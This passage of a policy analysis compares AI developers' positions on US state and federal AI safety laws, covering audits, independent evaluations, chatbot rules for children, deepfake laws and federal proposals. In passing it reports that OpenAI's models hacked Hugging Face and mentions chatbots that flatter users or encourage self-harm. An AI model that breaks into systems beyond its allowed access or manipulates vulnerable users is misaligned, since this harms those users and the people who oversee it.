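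The complaint is weaker against a compliance audit. An auditor checking whether a company ran the tests it promised mostly needs access to records, not the theory of safety required to judge whether a model is safe. Bos argued that an auditor can't certify the absence of "unreasonable" risk when nobody has defined the word. That would have been a good objection to SB 3261, but the enacted text of SB 315 contains no such standard. She is right that the auditing profession has no accepted standards for this work. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* counts roughly a year and a half between the bill's passage and the first audits to build the expertise.

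Later events have made the claim of impossibility look weaker. The signatories of September's Joint Commitment agreed to hire external safety auditors by the end of 2026, a year before the Illinois requirement begins. Auditors who are available to companies that make a promise should also be available to companies under a legal duty. However, a promised audit can be much looser than one that meets a statutory definition. The signatories also never claimed that auditing was impossible. NetChoice made that claim, and it states that its testimony does not necessarily represent its members' views.

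Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, a coalition of start-ups and small AI companies, objected to the cost for companies with few or no lawyers. SB 315 applies its main duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, but Kudon argued that the threshold would cover more companies as the industry grew. He also complained that the audit broke with the principle of three states following the same framework. OpenAI supported the bill even though it shared that principle.

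### Auditing and evaluation in Massachusetts

The Massachusetts Senate passed a $575.4 million economic development bill with AI regulations attached on 24 July 2026, according to the Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Senators pad $575 million economic development bill* (2026). The Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3224* (2026), an amendment from the day before, includes an annual audit in almost the same words as the Illinois law and a separate independent evaluation.

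| | Compliance audit | Independent evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | Did the developer follow its framework and meet its disclosure duties? | How dangerous are the developer's models? |
| Frequency | Every year | At least every 120 days |
| Access | Unredacted documents | Unredacted documents, the most capable models and answers to questions |
| Who publishes the findings | The developer | The evaluator, with a link from the developer |
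| Already law in Illinois | Yes, from 2028 | No |
| OpenAI | Prefers the Illinois version | Opposed |
| Anthropic | Supports | Supports |

Suppose a developer's framework calls for extra safeguards only if a model can guide a novice through every step of making a pathogen. The auditor checks that the developer ran the test and respected that threshold. An evaluator could report that the threshold is far too high and that the model is already dangerous below it. The developer must also publish a risk report at least every 180 days, and the evaluator must say whether its reasoning is rigorous and its conclusions are right. Evaluators must also judge whether the model could automate AI research in a way that makes catastrophic risks harder to control.

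Under the amendment, an outside evaluator would judge a model's danger, but the developer would still decide whether to release it and would not have to wait for the evaluation. Ryan (2026), in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*, confirms that the state could not use the findings to halt development.

The evaluator's independence is also limited. The developer chooses its evaluator and may pay it directly if no other funding exists, so an evaluator that wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient. Yew and Judge saw the same weakness in credit-rating agencies. The amendment is meant to reduce this weakness by forbidding payment that depends on the result and by requiring each evaluator to tell the Attorney General about its funding and its other work for the developer. It also directs the Attorney General to explore licensing and, if the legislature provides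 money, to arrange public or pooled funding.

### OpenAI's and Google's objections

Donnie Fowler, OpenAI's head of US state policy, compared the Illinois audit to an annual car inspection, in which a mechanic checks the brake lights and windscreen wipers. He told Ryan that the Massachusetts evaluation would be like taking the engine apart and putting it back together every few months.

Comparing the audit to a car inspection and the evaluation to taking the engine apart conveys the difference in depth and frequency, but it makes the audit seem more rigorous than it is. A state decides what a car must have to pass inspection, whereas in Illinois the developer writes most of the criteria for its own audit. The comparison also exaggerates the disruption an evaluation would cause, because a model can stay in use during testing. Evaluations would still be a considerable burden. A developer must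 hire an evaluator within 30 days of each risk report and hold an evaluation at least every 120 days. If it publishes a risk report every 180 days, the schedules don't line up, and it would need about four evaluations a year, each covering every category of catastrophic risk.

OpenAI's more serious warning was that the reviews would slow the release of cybersecurity models. These models can help defenders find and repair software flaws, so a delay could leave people exposed to the attacks lawmakers fear.

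Anthropic had taken a different view in July. When the Senate passed the bill, Fernandez wrote that it "raises the bar on AI safety" and still leaves room for innovation, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. *Massachusetts lawmaker says AI growth and guardrails can coexist* (Moberg, 2026) reports that Senator Barry Finegold, who sponsored the AI provisions, also argues that the state can add safeguards and still support innovation.

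The amendment supports these slogans. Since no release has to wait for an evaluation, OpenAI could publish a security model on the day it was ready and let the evaluators examine it afterwards. Any delay would be indirect. Evaluations would take up the time of the same specialists who prepare a release, and a company might hold a model back because it feared a bad public report, or because a published warning from an independent expert would help anyone suing it for negligence. So the delay OpenAI warns of is possible, but some of it would result from the evaluations working as intended.

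Google objected that no standards for such tests exist yet, which would leave the results and developers' compliance uncertain, according to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic backs a Massachusetts AI bill requiring independent model evaluations* (2026). The objection is stronger here than against the Illinois audit, because two competent evaluators could reach different conclusions about the same model. The amendment's timetable makes the problem worse. The Attorney General has a year from the law's effective date to develop the plan for evaluators, including standards for their qualifications, but the evaluations could begin on 1 January 2027. Uncertainty about compliance seems less of a problem, because the developer's duty is to hire an independent evaluator, give it access and answer its questions, whatever the evaluator concludes.

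### Which difference did OpenAI object to?

OpenAI wrote to Finegold and the negotiating committee on 18 and 19 August, asking Massachusetts to copy the Illinois audit. This is the closest the record comes to a controlled comparison, because OpenAI recommended one binding state requirement on catastrophic risk and opposed another, and neither changed a developer's formal liability. OpenAI's limit for state law therefore seems to have been somewhere between a compliance audit and the Massachusetts evaluation.

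Besides changing who judges the danger, the evaluation would happen three or four times as often as the Illinois audit, give evaluators access to the models as well as the paperwork, and have them publish their own findings. A company could accept an independent judgement once a year but object to one every 120 days. A bill with an annual evaluation would separate objections to independent judgement from objections to its frequency, but neither state offered one.

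OpenAI emphasised consistency between states. Its letters warned of "fragmented oversight", and Fowler told Ryan that inconsistency "doesn't mean safer. It just means confusion". But consistency doesn't fully explain OpenAI's objection to the evaluations, because it had supported Illinois when the state departed from the common model by adding the audit. Later in August it also asked California to add duties on monitoring and cybersecurity that the other states didn't have. A company can consistently want every state to follow the newest acceptable law, but it must still decide which additions are acceptable, and OpenAI accepted an audit and rejected frequent evaluations.

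OpenAI also said it wanted independent assessments to be handled federally, and in September it asked Congress for mandatory ones. So it may object more to a state running the evaluations than to the evaluations themselves. The Massachusetts comparison can't rule this out, because both bills are state bills.

The comparison is weaker for Google, which opposed the Massachusetts evaluations but took no clear position of its own on the Illinois audit. Its objection could therefore apply to outside checks of any kind.

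### Anthropic's strategy of successively stricter bills

Terms.Law (2026) describes Anthropic's support for state bills as a ratchet, in which each state imposes stronger obligations than the last and so raises standards across the industry. OpenAI's strategy is instead to have the states converge on a single standard. Three of Anthropic's positions fit the ratchet description well. It endorsed disclosure in California in 2025, then audits in Illinois, then independent evaluations in a Massachusetts bill it called "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country". Terms.Law also includes New York in the series, but the Future of Life Institute's survey recorded no position from Anthropic on the state's RAISE Act in November 2025.

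Under the graded version of the bindingness explanation, the most Anthropic would accept in 2024 seemed to be an enforceable duty to publish and follow a framework. If that limit still held in 2026, Anthropic should have opposed the Massachusetts evaluations, or at least kept quiet about them. Either the limit has risen a long way or it was never as low as Anthropic's letters on SB 1047 suggested. Self-interest could explain some of the change, since a requirement that Anthropic can meet comfortably may burden its competitors more. But the Massachusetts bill would pay outsiders to publish their disagreements with Anthropic's own risk reports several times a year, which is an odd thing for a company to seek if it mainly wants to judge its risks itself.

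None of the bills in this series that became law or passed a chamber would let anyone overrule Anthropic. California requires a developer to disclose, Illinois has an auditor check its conduct, and Massachusetts would let an evaluator contradict it in public. A stricter bill would ban releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk, as SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act did when the California and New York legislatures passed them. Anthropic supported such a ban in SB 3261, but SB 315 left it out.

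The Massachusetts step may not happen. The House passed its version of the economic development bill 148 to 2 on 8 July without any frontier AI provisions, and a conference committee has been negotiating since 30 July, according to Mendelsohn (2026) in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*. Finegold is one of the six negotiators. The talks could continue past July because new rules let lawmakers vote on conference bills after the end of the month, according to Healy (2026) in *July 31 isn't the hard deadline anymore*. Governor Maura Healey would have to sign the final bill. She left the safeguards out of her original proposal and is trying to attract AI companies to the state.

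In early December the bill was still in conference. The House's chief budget writer, Aaron Michlewitz, said lawmakers might not finish all 12 bills then under negotiation, while his Senate counterpart was optimistic. The AI provisions could fail because of a dispute over housing or taxes that has nothing to do with OpenAI or Google. The session ends on 5 January 2027, and unfinished bills do not carry over to the next session.

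## Do developers oppose binding rules on present harms as firmly?

Both explanations predict that developers will resist binding rules on present harms, so telling them apart requires comparing how strongly developers resist. If the type of harm mattered, a developer would oppose a law on teenagers' use of chatbots more strongly than an equally strict law on biological weapons. A developer's support for a strict rule on a present harm counts against both explanations.

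California offers the closest comparison because its legislature worked on chatbot and frontier safety legislation in the same sessions, and many of the same associations lobbied on both.

### SB 243 and AB 1064

California law defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. Apps such as Character.AI and Replika, which offer users an artificial friend or partner, clearly meet this definition. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), an analysis of a later bill, general-purpose products such as ChatGPT and Gemini can meet it too. Frontier developers therefore stood to have their own products regulated.

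The legislature passed two bills on these chatbots in September 2025. SB 243, by Senator Steve Padilla, required companies to tell users they were talking to AI if users might otherwise be misled, and to publish a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. Companies also had to remind users they knew to be minors every three hours to take a break, and give them some protection from sexual content. Anyone injured by a violation could sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever was greater.

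AB 1064, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, went much further than SB 243, which required companies to take certain precautions. It would have barred companies from offering a companion chatbot to children unless the chatbot was "not foreseeably capable" of encouraging self-harm, having sexual exchanges with a child or doing other listed harm. It would also have let children who suffered actual harm sue. On a strict reading, a company could have taken every sensible precaution and still broken the law, since nobody can rule out a harmful answer from a language model.

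The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and the Chamber of Progress all opposed AB 1064. *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills* (Lima-Strong, 2025) found that TechNet and the Chamber of Progress had each reported spending nearly $200,000 on lobbying in the first half of the year, though this covered many bills. The American Innovators Network, the start-up coalition that later fought the Illinois audit, ran more than two dozen online advertisements warning that AB 1064 would "hurt classrooms". CCIA objected to "subjective" standards, such as a rule against prioritizing validation of a user's beliefs over accuracy. Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025) reported that critics also complained that the bill would have required factually accurate answers.

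OpenAI's own lobbyists also opposed the bill, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*. This is better evidence of the company's view than the associations' positions are, since TechNet's members had already disagreed publicly about SB 1047.

Meanwhile, the legislature was weakening SB 243. It removed a requirement for outside audits, exempted products such as video games and smart speakers, and delayed some duties. TechNet later told legislators that the audit requirement was removed "following industry engagement". Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, withdrew its support days before the final vote. So did the Tech Oversight Project and California's branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics, which feared that the bill would mislead parents into thinking their children were safe. Padilla replied that a bill protects nobody unless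 it becomes law.

CCIA and the Chamber of Progress, which had opposed SB 243, came to support it as the alternative to AB 1064. TechNet and the American Innovators Network still opposed both bills. TechNet's remaining complaint, quoted in the Daily Journal's *Tech groups ask Newsom to veto child chatbot restriction bills*, was that the definition of a companion chatbot still included general-purpose models.

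CCIA and the Chamber of Progress both opposed SB 53, the catastrophic-risk bill, in the same month. They were therefore friendlier to SB 243, a binding chatbot law on a present harm, even though only SB 243 let injured users sue. The harm-type explanation predicts the opposite, but the associations were choosing between SB 243 and a stricter bill they liked much less, while SB 53 had no stricter rival awaiting Newsom's decision.

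Newsom signed SB 243 and vetoed AB 1064 on 13 October 2025. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Newsom Sides with Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff*, quotes his worry that AB 1064 might "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on chatbots for minors. He had acted similarly on catastrophic risk, vetoing SB 1047 and then signing SB 53. SB 53 left the safety standard to the developer, much as SB 243 let companies write their own protocols. The trade associations, at least, seem to have cared more about how much a law left to the company than about whether the danger was a pandemic or a chatbot that encouraged self-harm.

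### OpenAI's ballot measure

Common Sense Media responded to the veto by taking the issue to voters, and OpenAI prepared a competing ballot measure. On 9 January 2026 they merged the two into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. According to Common Sense Media (2026), the act would require companies to estimate users' ages, prevent emotional dependency and simulated romance, give parents control, stop advertising aimed at children, and undergo independent audits.

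OpenAI wouldn't have sponsored a binding rule on present harms if it objected to all such rules. But it had a reason to write the measure, because voters might otherwise have adopted Common Sense Media's original version. Under California's constitution, the legislature can amend a statute that voters have passed only if the statute allows it or the voters agree, so whoever drafts a ballot measure can set rules that last a long time.

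In March 2026 a coalition of children's advocates and civil society groups published an open letter against letting OpenAI write its own regulations. Children Now, an advocacy group, said the measure had "numerous loopholes" and serious limits on enforcement. OpenAI and Common Sense Media halted the campaign, and the work moved back to the legislature.

### SB 1119, from opposition to endorsement

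Padilla's SB 1119 built on the ballot measure. In July the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA, SIIA and TechNet as "oppose unless amended". No frontier developer was listed under its own name. The associations had accepted, or at least grown used to, much of the general idea, but they objected to annual audits, punitive damages and the ban on "excessively sycophantic" answers, which flatter users to keep them engaged. TechNet argued that a one-hour limit might suit a companionship app but not a 17-year-old using a general assistant for school work.

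The table compares the version that the committee analysed with the law as enacted, which GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces.

| | 25 June 2026 | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audit | Every year, once the Attorney General has written the rules | By 2029, then every two years, and before some riskier updates |
| Smaller companies | Same audit duty | No audit until 2032 if revenue is under $500 million |
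| Families' right to sue | For actual harm from any violation | For actual harm from breaches of the main safety duties; emotional harm must be serious |
| Punitive damages | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Memory of earlier conversations | Off unless a parent consents | Off by default, with an exception for users aged 16 and 17 if the company has effective guardrails |
| Push notifications | Off at certain hours | Off by default |
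| Time limits | One hour per session, two per day, unless a parent changes them | Same |
| Simulated romance | Not mentioned | Companies must take reasonable measures to prevent it |

Legislators made concessions on audits and lawsuits but tightened some of the product rules. The final law also deleted SB 243's separate duties towards minors, which addressed TechNet's complaint that companies would have to follow two overlapping sets of rules.

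The legislature made its last amendments on Friday, 28 August, including one that narrowed when families could sue. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom Before Kids’ AI Chatbot Safety* cites a Politico report that OpenAI's chief executive had tried to reach Newsom that week to influence the bill. A person familiar with the matter denied that the two spoke directly, and nobody has shown that Altman caused any of the changes. In a letter dated the same day as the amendments, OpenAI (2026) told Newsom that it "strongly supports" the bill.

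The bill passed the Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4, according to the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*. Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026. The law bears the name of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself in 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that companies will have to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. The law's text is a little weaker, because if the threat is credible and imminent, the company can instead connect the child directly to a crisis helpline, though it must try to tell a parent once it knows that serious self-harm has happened.

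SB 1119 is much more binding than SB 53. California, not the company, decides how long a child can chat by default and which kinds of answer the company must try to prevent. According to *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026), a company must either determine every user's age or give everyone the children's protections. The penalty for negligence is up to $5,000 per affected child, so a wrong default setting affecting 10,000 children could cost $50 million. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation.

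OpenAI endorsed SB 1119 even though the law created new liability, which shows a willingness that the Illinois bills could not. Ten days earlier, the company had written to Massachusetts legislators to oppose independent evaluations for catastrophic risk. So in August 2026, OpenAI was in some respects willing to accept tighter rules on a present harm than on catastrophe.

OpenAI may have had less to lose than this suggests. It had launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August, with parental controls, break reminders and stronger defaults for sensitive subjects. O'Leary (2026), in *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety*, presents the bill as building on measures OpenAI already had. Her list of seven requirements that the company strongly supports includes audits but omits the time limits and the families' right to sue. She also argues at some length for the benefits of memory,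 which the final text treated more flexibly than the June version did. Opposing a popular bill named after a boy whose parents blamed ChatGPT for his death would also have been damaging. The endorsement shows that OpenAI found these duties acceptable, but not necessarily that it wanted them.

SB 1119 and the Massachusetts proposal also differ in who assesses the risk. Under SB 1119, the company assesses the risks to children, and the auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law. Neither OpenAI nor TechNet took a very different position on audits for catastrophic risk than for risks to children. OpenAI also accepted compliance audits for catastrophic risk in Illinois, and TechNet opposed mandatory audits for both kinds of risk, for similar reasons.

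### Google's support for narrower chatbot laws

Google supported bills from early 2026 in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona that would have set binding rules for chatbots. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* compared these and three other states' bills with a law that Oregon had just passed. All six would have imposed duties similar to Oregon's, such as reminding users that a chatbot isn't human and preventing answers that encourage suicide. But five of the six exempted chatbots built into another service, which could have excluded some of Google's and Meta's products. The bills also limited victims' ability to sue, and the most restrictive let only the state attorney general enforce the rules.

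The bills also limited when a company had to treat a user as a child. Hawaii's version required "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty". Safety advocates called such wording a loophole for companies that have good reason to suspect a user's age but haven't been told it. The Chamber of Progress, whose members include Google and OpenAI, worried instead that even this wording could push companies into intrusive age checks. Such checks are a real drawback, so a company could want a narrow definition of a minor for reasons other than avoiding responsibility.

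A Google representative suggested changes to Hawaii's bill at a hearing in March, but the similar wording of the six bills doesn't prove that Google drafted them. In September, McQue (2026) reported in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that technology companies were still trying to exempt some of their key products from such rules. Google's support is therefore evidence against the claim that developers resist every binding rule, but weaker evidence that Google would accept a rule that changed its main products.

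### Deepfakes and political advertising

In August 2024, the same month it invited states to legislate on deepfakes, OpenAI endorsed California's AB 3211 (Tong, *OpenAI supports California AI bill requiring ‘watermarking’ of synthetic content*). The bill, which never became law, would have required technology companies to label AI-generated content, from harmless memes to deepfakes of political candidates. OpenAI was therefore supporting a binding California bill on a present harm while opposing another on catastrophe.

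The duty in AB 3211 fell partly on developers, so those who supported it were accepting a binding obligation. But watermarking was already the White House promise that frontier developers had kept best. The bill would have turned existing practice into law and made competitors follow it. Rules that cover only political advertisements usually impose even less on developers. California's AB 2355, for example, requires the political committee behind an AI-made advertisement to disclose how it was made, but imposes no duty on the developer of the image generator.

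Two federal measures deal with deepfakes of real people. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without consent, including AI-generated ones. It also requires online platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the removal duty, and the Act gives victims no new right to sue. It requires almost nothing of companies that only make models. Meta supported the Act even though it has to run the removal process on Facebook and Instagram.

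The NO FAKES Act, a Senate bill first introduced in 2024, would give people a right over digital copies of their voice and likeness and let them sue. OpenAI endorsed it that year, and Google's YouTube did so in 2025. In principle, both were accepting private lawsuits. But the bill is aimed mainly at people who make or share unauthorised copies and at products designed chiefly for that purpose. It would protect platforms that remove copies after notice, and it would mostly not cover general-purpose models.

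Developers may also support federal deepfake laws as part of a trade. In June 2026 the White House was negotiating with Congress to combine preemption of some state AI laws with bills on deepfakes and children's safety, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). A developer might accept a new federal duty about deepfakes if the same package removed stricter state laws. Such a trade can't explain OpenAI's position on AB 3211, which was a state bill.

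Elon Musk's companies have behaved more as the harm-type explanation predicts. Musk endorsed SB 1047, but a few months later his social network X sued to block a California law that required large platforms to remove or label deceptive election deepfakes. In April 2025, weeks after merging with xAI, X sued Minnesota over its ban on election deepfakes. However, X objected on free speech grounds, and laws that restrict what users can post raise that issue in a way that safety tests don't. Both laws also threatened X's business as a platform more than xAI's as a developer.

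### Automated decisions

Companies use AI to help decide whom to hire, lend to or insure, and these decisions can discriminate against identifiable people. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 would have required the developers of such systems and the organisations that use them to take "reasonable care" to prevent discrimination. Only the state's attorney general could enforce it. Technology and business associations campaigned to narrow and delay the law, and in 2025 the legislature postponed its start from February to June 2026.

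The final version of SB 1047 used the same standard, and the industry opposed that standard for discrimination as it had for catastrophic harm. It opposed the Colorado Act even though private parties could not sue under it. This is some of the better evidence that the industry cared less about the type of harm than about who judged a company's conduct.

California's AB 1018, another bill by Bauer-Kahan, would have required developers to test systems used for important decisions and users of those systems to notify the people affected. The California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet opposed it, and it stalled in the state Senate in September 2025. The next month, according to O'Melveny's *California Continues its Push to Regulate AI* (2025), Newsom vetoed an employment-related AI measure and signed new protections against deepfake pornography.

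California legislators returned to the subject of employment in 2026 with SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act". Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) explain in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* that the version the legislature passed would forbid employers to discipline or dismiss a worker solely on the basis of an automated system. An employer that relied primarily on such a system would have to notify the worker and have a human corroborate the result.

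Almost all of that burden falls on employers. The California Chamber of Commerce represents employers of every kind, so its opposition to automated-decision bills is weak evidence of what Anthropic or OpenAI wants. OpenAI's 2024 suggestion that states legislate on bias in hiring is also a smaller concession than it looks, because much of the work of complying would fall to other companies.

### What the supported laws have in common

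All the laws in the table concern present harms, yet the industry supported some and fought others. The type of harm can't explain that difference, although it could still affect how hostile developers are on average.

| Law or bill | Who bears the main duty | Can individuals sue under it? | Main change to products | Positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 243 | Chatbot company | Yes | Notices, reminders, self-harm protocol | CCIA and Chamber of Progress for; TechNet against |
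| AB 1064 | Chatbot company | Yes | No access for children unless the chatbot meets a strict safety test | OpenAI and trade associations against |
| SB 1119 | Chatbot company | Yes, for the main duties | Age checks, time limits, parental controls | OpenAI for the final text; associations against the June text unless amended |
| Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona bills | Chatbot company, with exemptions | Limited or not at all | Notices and self-harm safeguards, unless exempt | Google for |
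| AB 3211 | Developer and platform | No | Labels on AI-made content | OpenAI for |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act | Person who posts the image; platform | No | Removal process on platforms | Meta for |
| NO FAKES Act | Maker or host of the copy | Yes | Little for general-purpose models | OpenAI and YouTube for |
| Colorado AI Act | Developer and user of the system | No | Risk management, documentation, notices | Trade associations against |

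Whether a bill lets individuals sue is a poor predictor of the industry's position on it. LexisNexis' *CA Policymakers Zero in on Chatbots* (2025) notes that technology groups preferred SB 243 even though it let individuals sue, and OpenAI later accepted private lawsuits in SB 1119. The associations fought Colorado's law, which did not include a right to sue. The late changes to SB 1119 and the bills that Google supported suggest that companies do care about lawsuits, but they seem more inclined to narrow the right to sue than to reject a bill because of it.

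Who bears the duty explains more of developers' positions, but not all of them. Developers readily supported the NO FAKES Act, which would fall mostly on others. But OpenAI also supported SB 1119, and Meta supported the TAKE IT DOWN Act, even though each company had to do much of the work itself.

Developers' positions correspond most closely to how far a law would move a company from what it already does and whether the company can tell in advance what compliance requires. OpenAI had promised to label AI-made content before it backed AB 3211, and it had a version of ChatGPT for teenagers before it backed SB 1119. AB 1064 and the Colorado law, by contrast, set standards that a company could fail to meet even if it took precautions. The two features usually occur together in these cases, so it's impossible to tell from them which matters more.

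A company can also change its practice because it expects a law. OpenAI spent much of 2026 helping to design rules for teenagers' chatbots and launched ChatGPT for Teens less than two weeks before SB 1119 passed. The product may therefore resemble the bill partly because OpenAI had already changed it in response to the prospect of a binding rule, before it endorsed the bill.

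## What kind of federal law do developers now ask for?

OpenAI opposed independent evaluations in Massachusetts while saying it wanted federal ones. If a developer objects only to the level of government, the federal law it asks for should be at least as binding as the state laws it opposes. By late 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had each described the federal arrangement they wanted, so their proposals can be checked against this standard.

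### OpenAI's move from voluntary to mandatory rules

In March 2025, when the White House was collecting ideas for its AI Action Plan, OpenAI proposed that developers voluntarily let a federal body review their models in exchange for relief from state AI laws. Lehane offered California much the same trade that August, and the liability shield in Illinois's SB 3444 worked in a similar way.

By June 2026, OpenAI was asking for binding obligations instead of voluntary ones. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that Congress require large developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents, secure their unreleased model weights and hire an outside auditor every year. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models, would also evaluate the most capable models before release, once it had the staff and expertise. OpenAI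 still wanted Congress to displace state laws on the same risks once the federal framework was in place.

OpenAI calls this route "reverse federalism". States pass near-identical laws that together amount to a national standard, which Congress then adopts while preempting state law on the subject. *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) described how three states had built up the standard by July. California established disclosure, New York showed that another state could adopt the approach, and Illinois added the audit. Lehane also warned states against "mission creep", by which he meant managing major national security risks or conducting highly technical reviews. Nine days later, the Massachusetts Senate passed its requirement for independent evaluations. Reverse federalism lets states help make the law, but mostly by copying one another, because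 a state that moves first with something stricter creates the patchwork OpenAI wants to avoid.

OpenAI relaxed this position somewhat in September. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) called for mandatory federal rules tied to what models can do, and wrote that states need not freeze their requirements in the meantime. He also endorsed four California bills on their way to Newsom. One was SB 1119, on children's chatbots. SB 813 would create a process for designating independent organisations qualified to assess AI risks, and AB 1405 would set registration, independence and transparency rules for AI auditors. AB 1864 would make companies that sell synthetic DNA, or the machines that print it, follow federal screening standards, so that a customer could not easily order the ingredients of a pathogen.

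Lehane said OpenAI had not previously endorsed some of these bills and had reconsidered because of a "recent jump in capabilities". His evidence was that AI agents can now do some research tasks that would take skilled people several days. That is a reasonable ground for reconsidering, but apart from SB 1119, the bills required little of OpenAI. AB 1405 regulates auditors, AB 1864 regulates gene-synthesis companies, and SB 813, as Lehane describes it, creates a supply of assessors without requiring anyone to hire one. All four had already passed the legislature. The request for mandatory federal rules is much better evidence of a change than these endorsements.

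The same essay lists SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act among the laws that OpenAI "has supported". But OpenAI had taken no public position on either by November 2025 and reportedly lobbied against SB 53, so "supported" seems to describe OpenAI's later view of laws that already existed.

OpenAI published its blueprint before its models hacked Hugging Face, so the incident can't have caused the switch from voluntary to mandatory rules, though it may account for the urgency in September. By June, however, the Illinois legislature had joined California and New York in passing a frontier AI law. OpenAI could no longer avoid mandates altogether and was choosing between one federal mandate and a growing number of state ones.

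On 15 September OpenAI backed parts of the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress that would require independent audits. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* describes this as the first time the company had supported a federal mandate for outside assessment. It was the first time OpenAI had backed such a mandate in a bill, but the company had already asked for annual audits in its June blueprint.

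### What each developer would have Congress enact

Anthropic and Google published their proposals within weeks of OpenAI's. Mark Zuckerberg set out Meta's view in an essay, *The Future Is for Everyone*. Pielemeier and colleagues compare the essay with the other companies' proposals but leave out xAI.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the safety standard | Developer's framework; CAISI writes test methods with developers' help | Developer's framework; law lists four risks; agency may set standards for evaluators | Industry-funded body under federal supervision | Unclear |
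| Who tests or checks | Developer, annual auditor, CAISI, certified assessors | Developer and independent evaluator | Developer and audit firms | Government gets partly trained models |
| Release veto | No | Yes, on listed grounds | No; developer certifies its own model | No |
| Liability | No "blanket" safe harbour | Compliance gives no immunity | Unclear | Unclear |
| Preemption | Yes, for frontier safety | Only for an equally strong federal law, and narrowly | No explicit position | Unclear |

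Suppose tests show that a new model gives a novice substantial help with making a pathogen. Under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI would recommend safeguards. The developer could still release the model if it published the findings and its response to them, or if CAISI missed a legal deadline because it was short of staff. The blueprint explicitly states that CAISI's role is "not to approve or block deployments", contrary to Pielemeier and colleagues, who write that OpenAI doesn't address whether CAISI should be able to halt a release.

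Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a line-by-line commentary that shares the blueprint's title, concludes that the mandatory evaluation is closer to an advisory one. Khan adds that the deadline would make the evaluation bind developers least when CAISI was busiest, and suggests a time-limited extension instead of automatic permission. This criticism is hard to answer. Khan may slightly underrate how much publicity could restrain developers without a government veto. If a company had to publish the government's finding that its model helped novices make pathogens, and released the model anyway, anyone who later sued the company could use the finding as evidence. But as Khan points out, neither disclosure nor a lawsuit undoes a catastrophe.

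Anthropic (2026) gives the government more power in its Advanced AI Framework. Under the most detailed option, an agency could act against a developer in four situations:

- The developer has not published the required reports or evaluations.
- Its evaluator was not qualified or disinterested enough.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The developer's assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with the safeguards switched on.

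The pathogen model would fall under the last of these. The agency could then seek a fine, a ban on releasing more models until the developer fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, limits on a model already in use. Fines would grow with a company's global revenue, whereas SB 53 caps them at $1 million.

Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei compared this kind of regulation to the rules for cars, aeroplanes and drugs. The comparison is a little generous, because an airliner can't carry passengers until a regulator has certified it, while under Anthropic's option no release would have to wait for the agency's approval. Anthropic also offers legislators several ways to restrain the agency, such as making it go to court for every remedy and forbidding it to act on its own assessment of a model's danger. With both restraints, the evaluator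 would judge the danger, a court would order any remedy, and officials would decide only whether to bring a case. The framework also allows for a lighter version at first, so the strength of Anthropic's request depends on which options legislators choose.

The framework goes well beyond what Anthropic accepted in 2024. Amodei said in June that Anthropic and other safety advocates had concentrated on transparency laws because little more seemed politically possible, and that evidence from its model Claude Mythos Preview had since made the risks undeniable. By this account, Anthropic would have accepted stronger laws than its positions on state bills suggested. That explanation fits its support for SB 53 better than its letters on SB 1047, in which it argued on the merits that regulators would often be wrong about precautions. The framework's restraints on the agency still reflect that concern.

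Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* proposes a frontier AI regulatory organisation, or FARO, which industry would fund and a federal agency would supervise. Independent and industry representatives would govern it, according to Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm*. Google cites existing organisations as models for FARO, and how tightly it would bind developers depends on which one Congress followed. One is the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which writes power grid standards that become mandatory when a federal regulator approves them. Another is the American Medical Association, a society with voluntary membership for doctors.

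Google is also unclear about whether the audits would be required. Pielemeier and colleagues describe annual audits by established firms. But Walker (2026), Google's president of global affairs, says in the post *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance* that FARO would verify "independent, voluntary audits". If the audits are voluntary, Google's plan requires less on audits than the Illinois law does. The developer of the pathogen model would certify to FARO that the model was ready for release, and no official would have a general power to stop the release.

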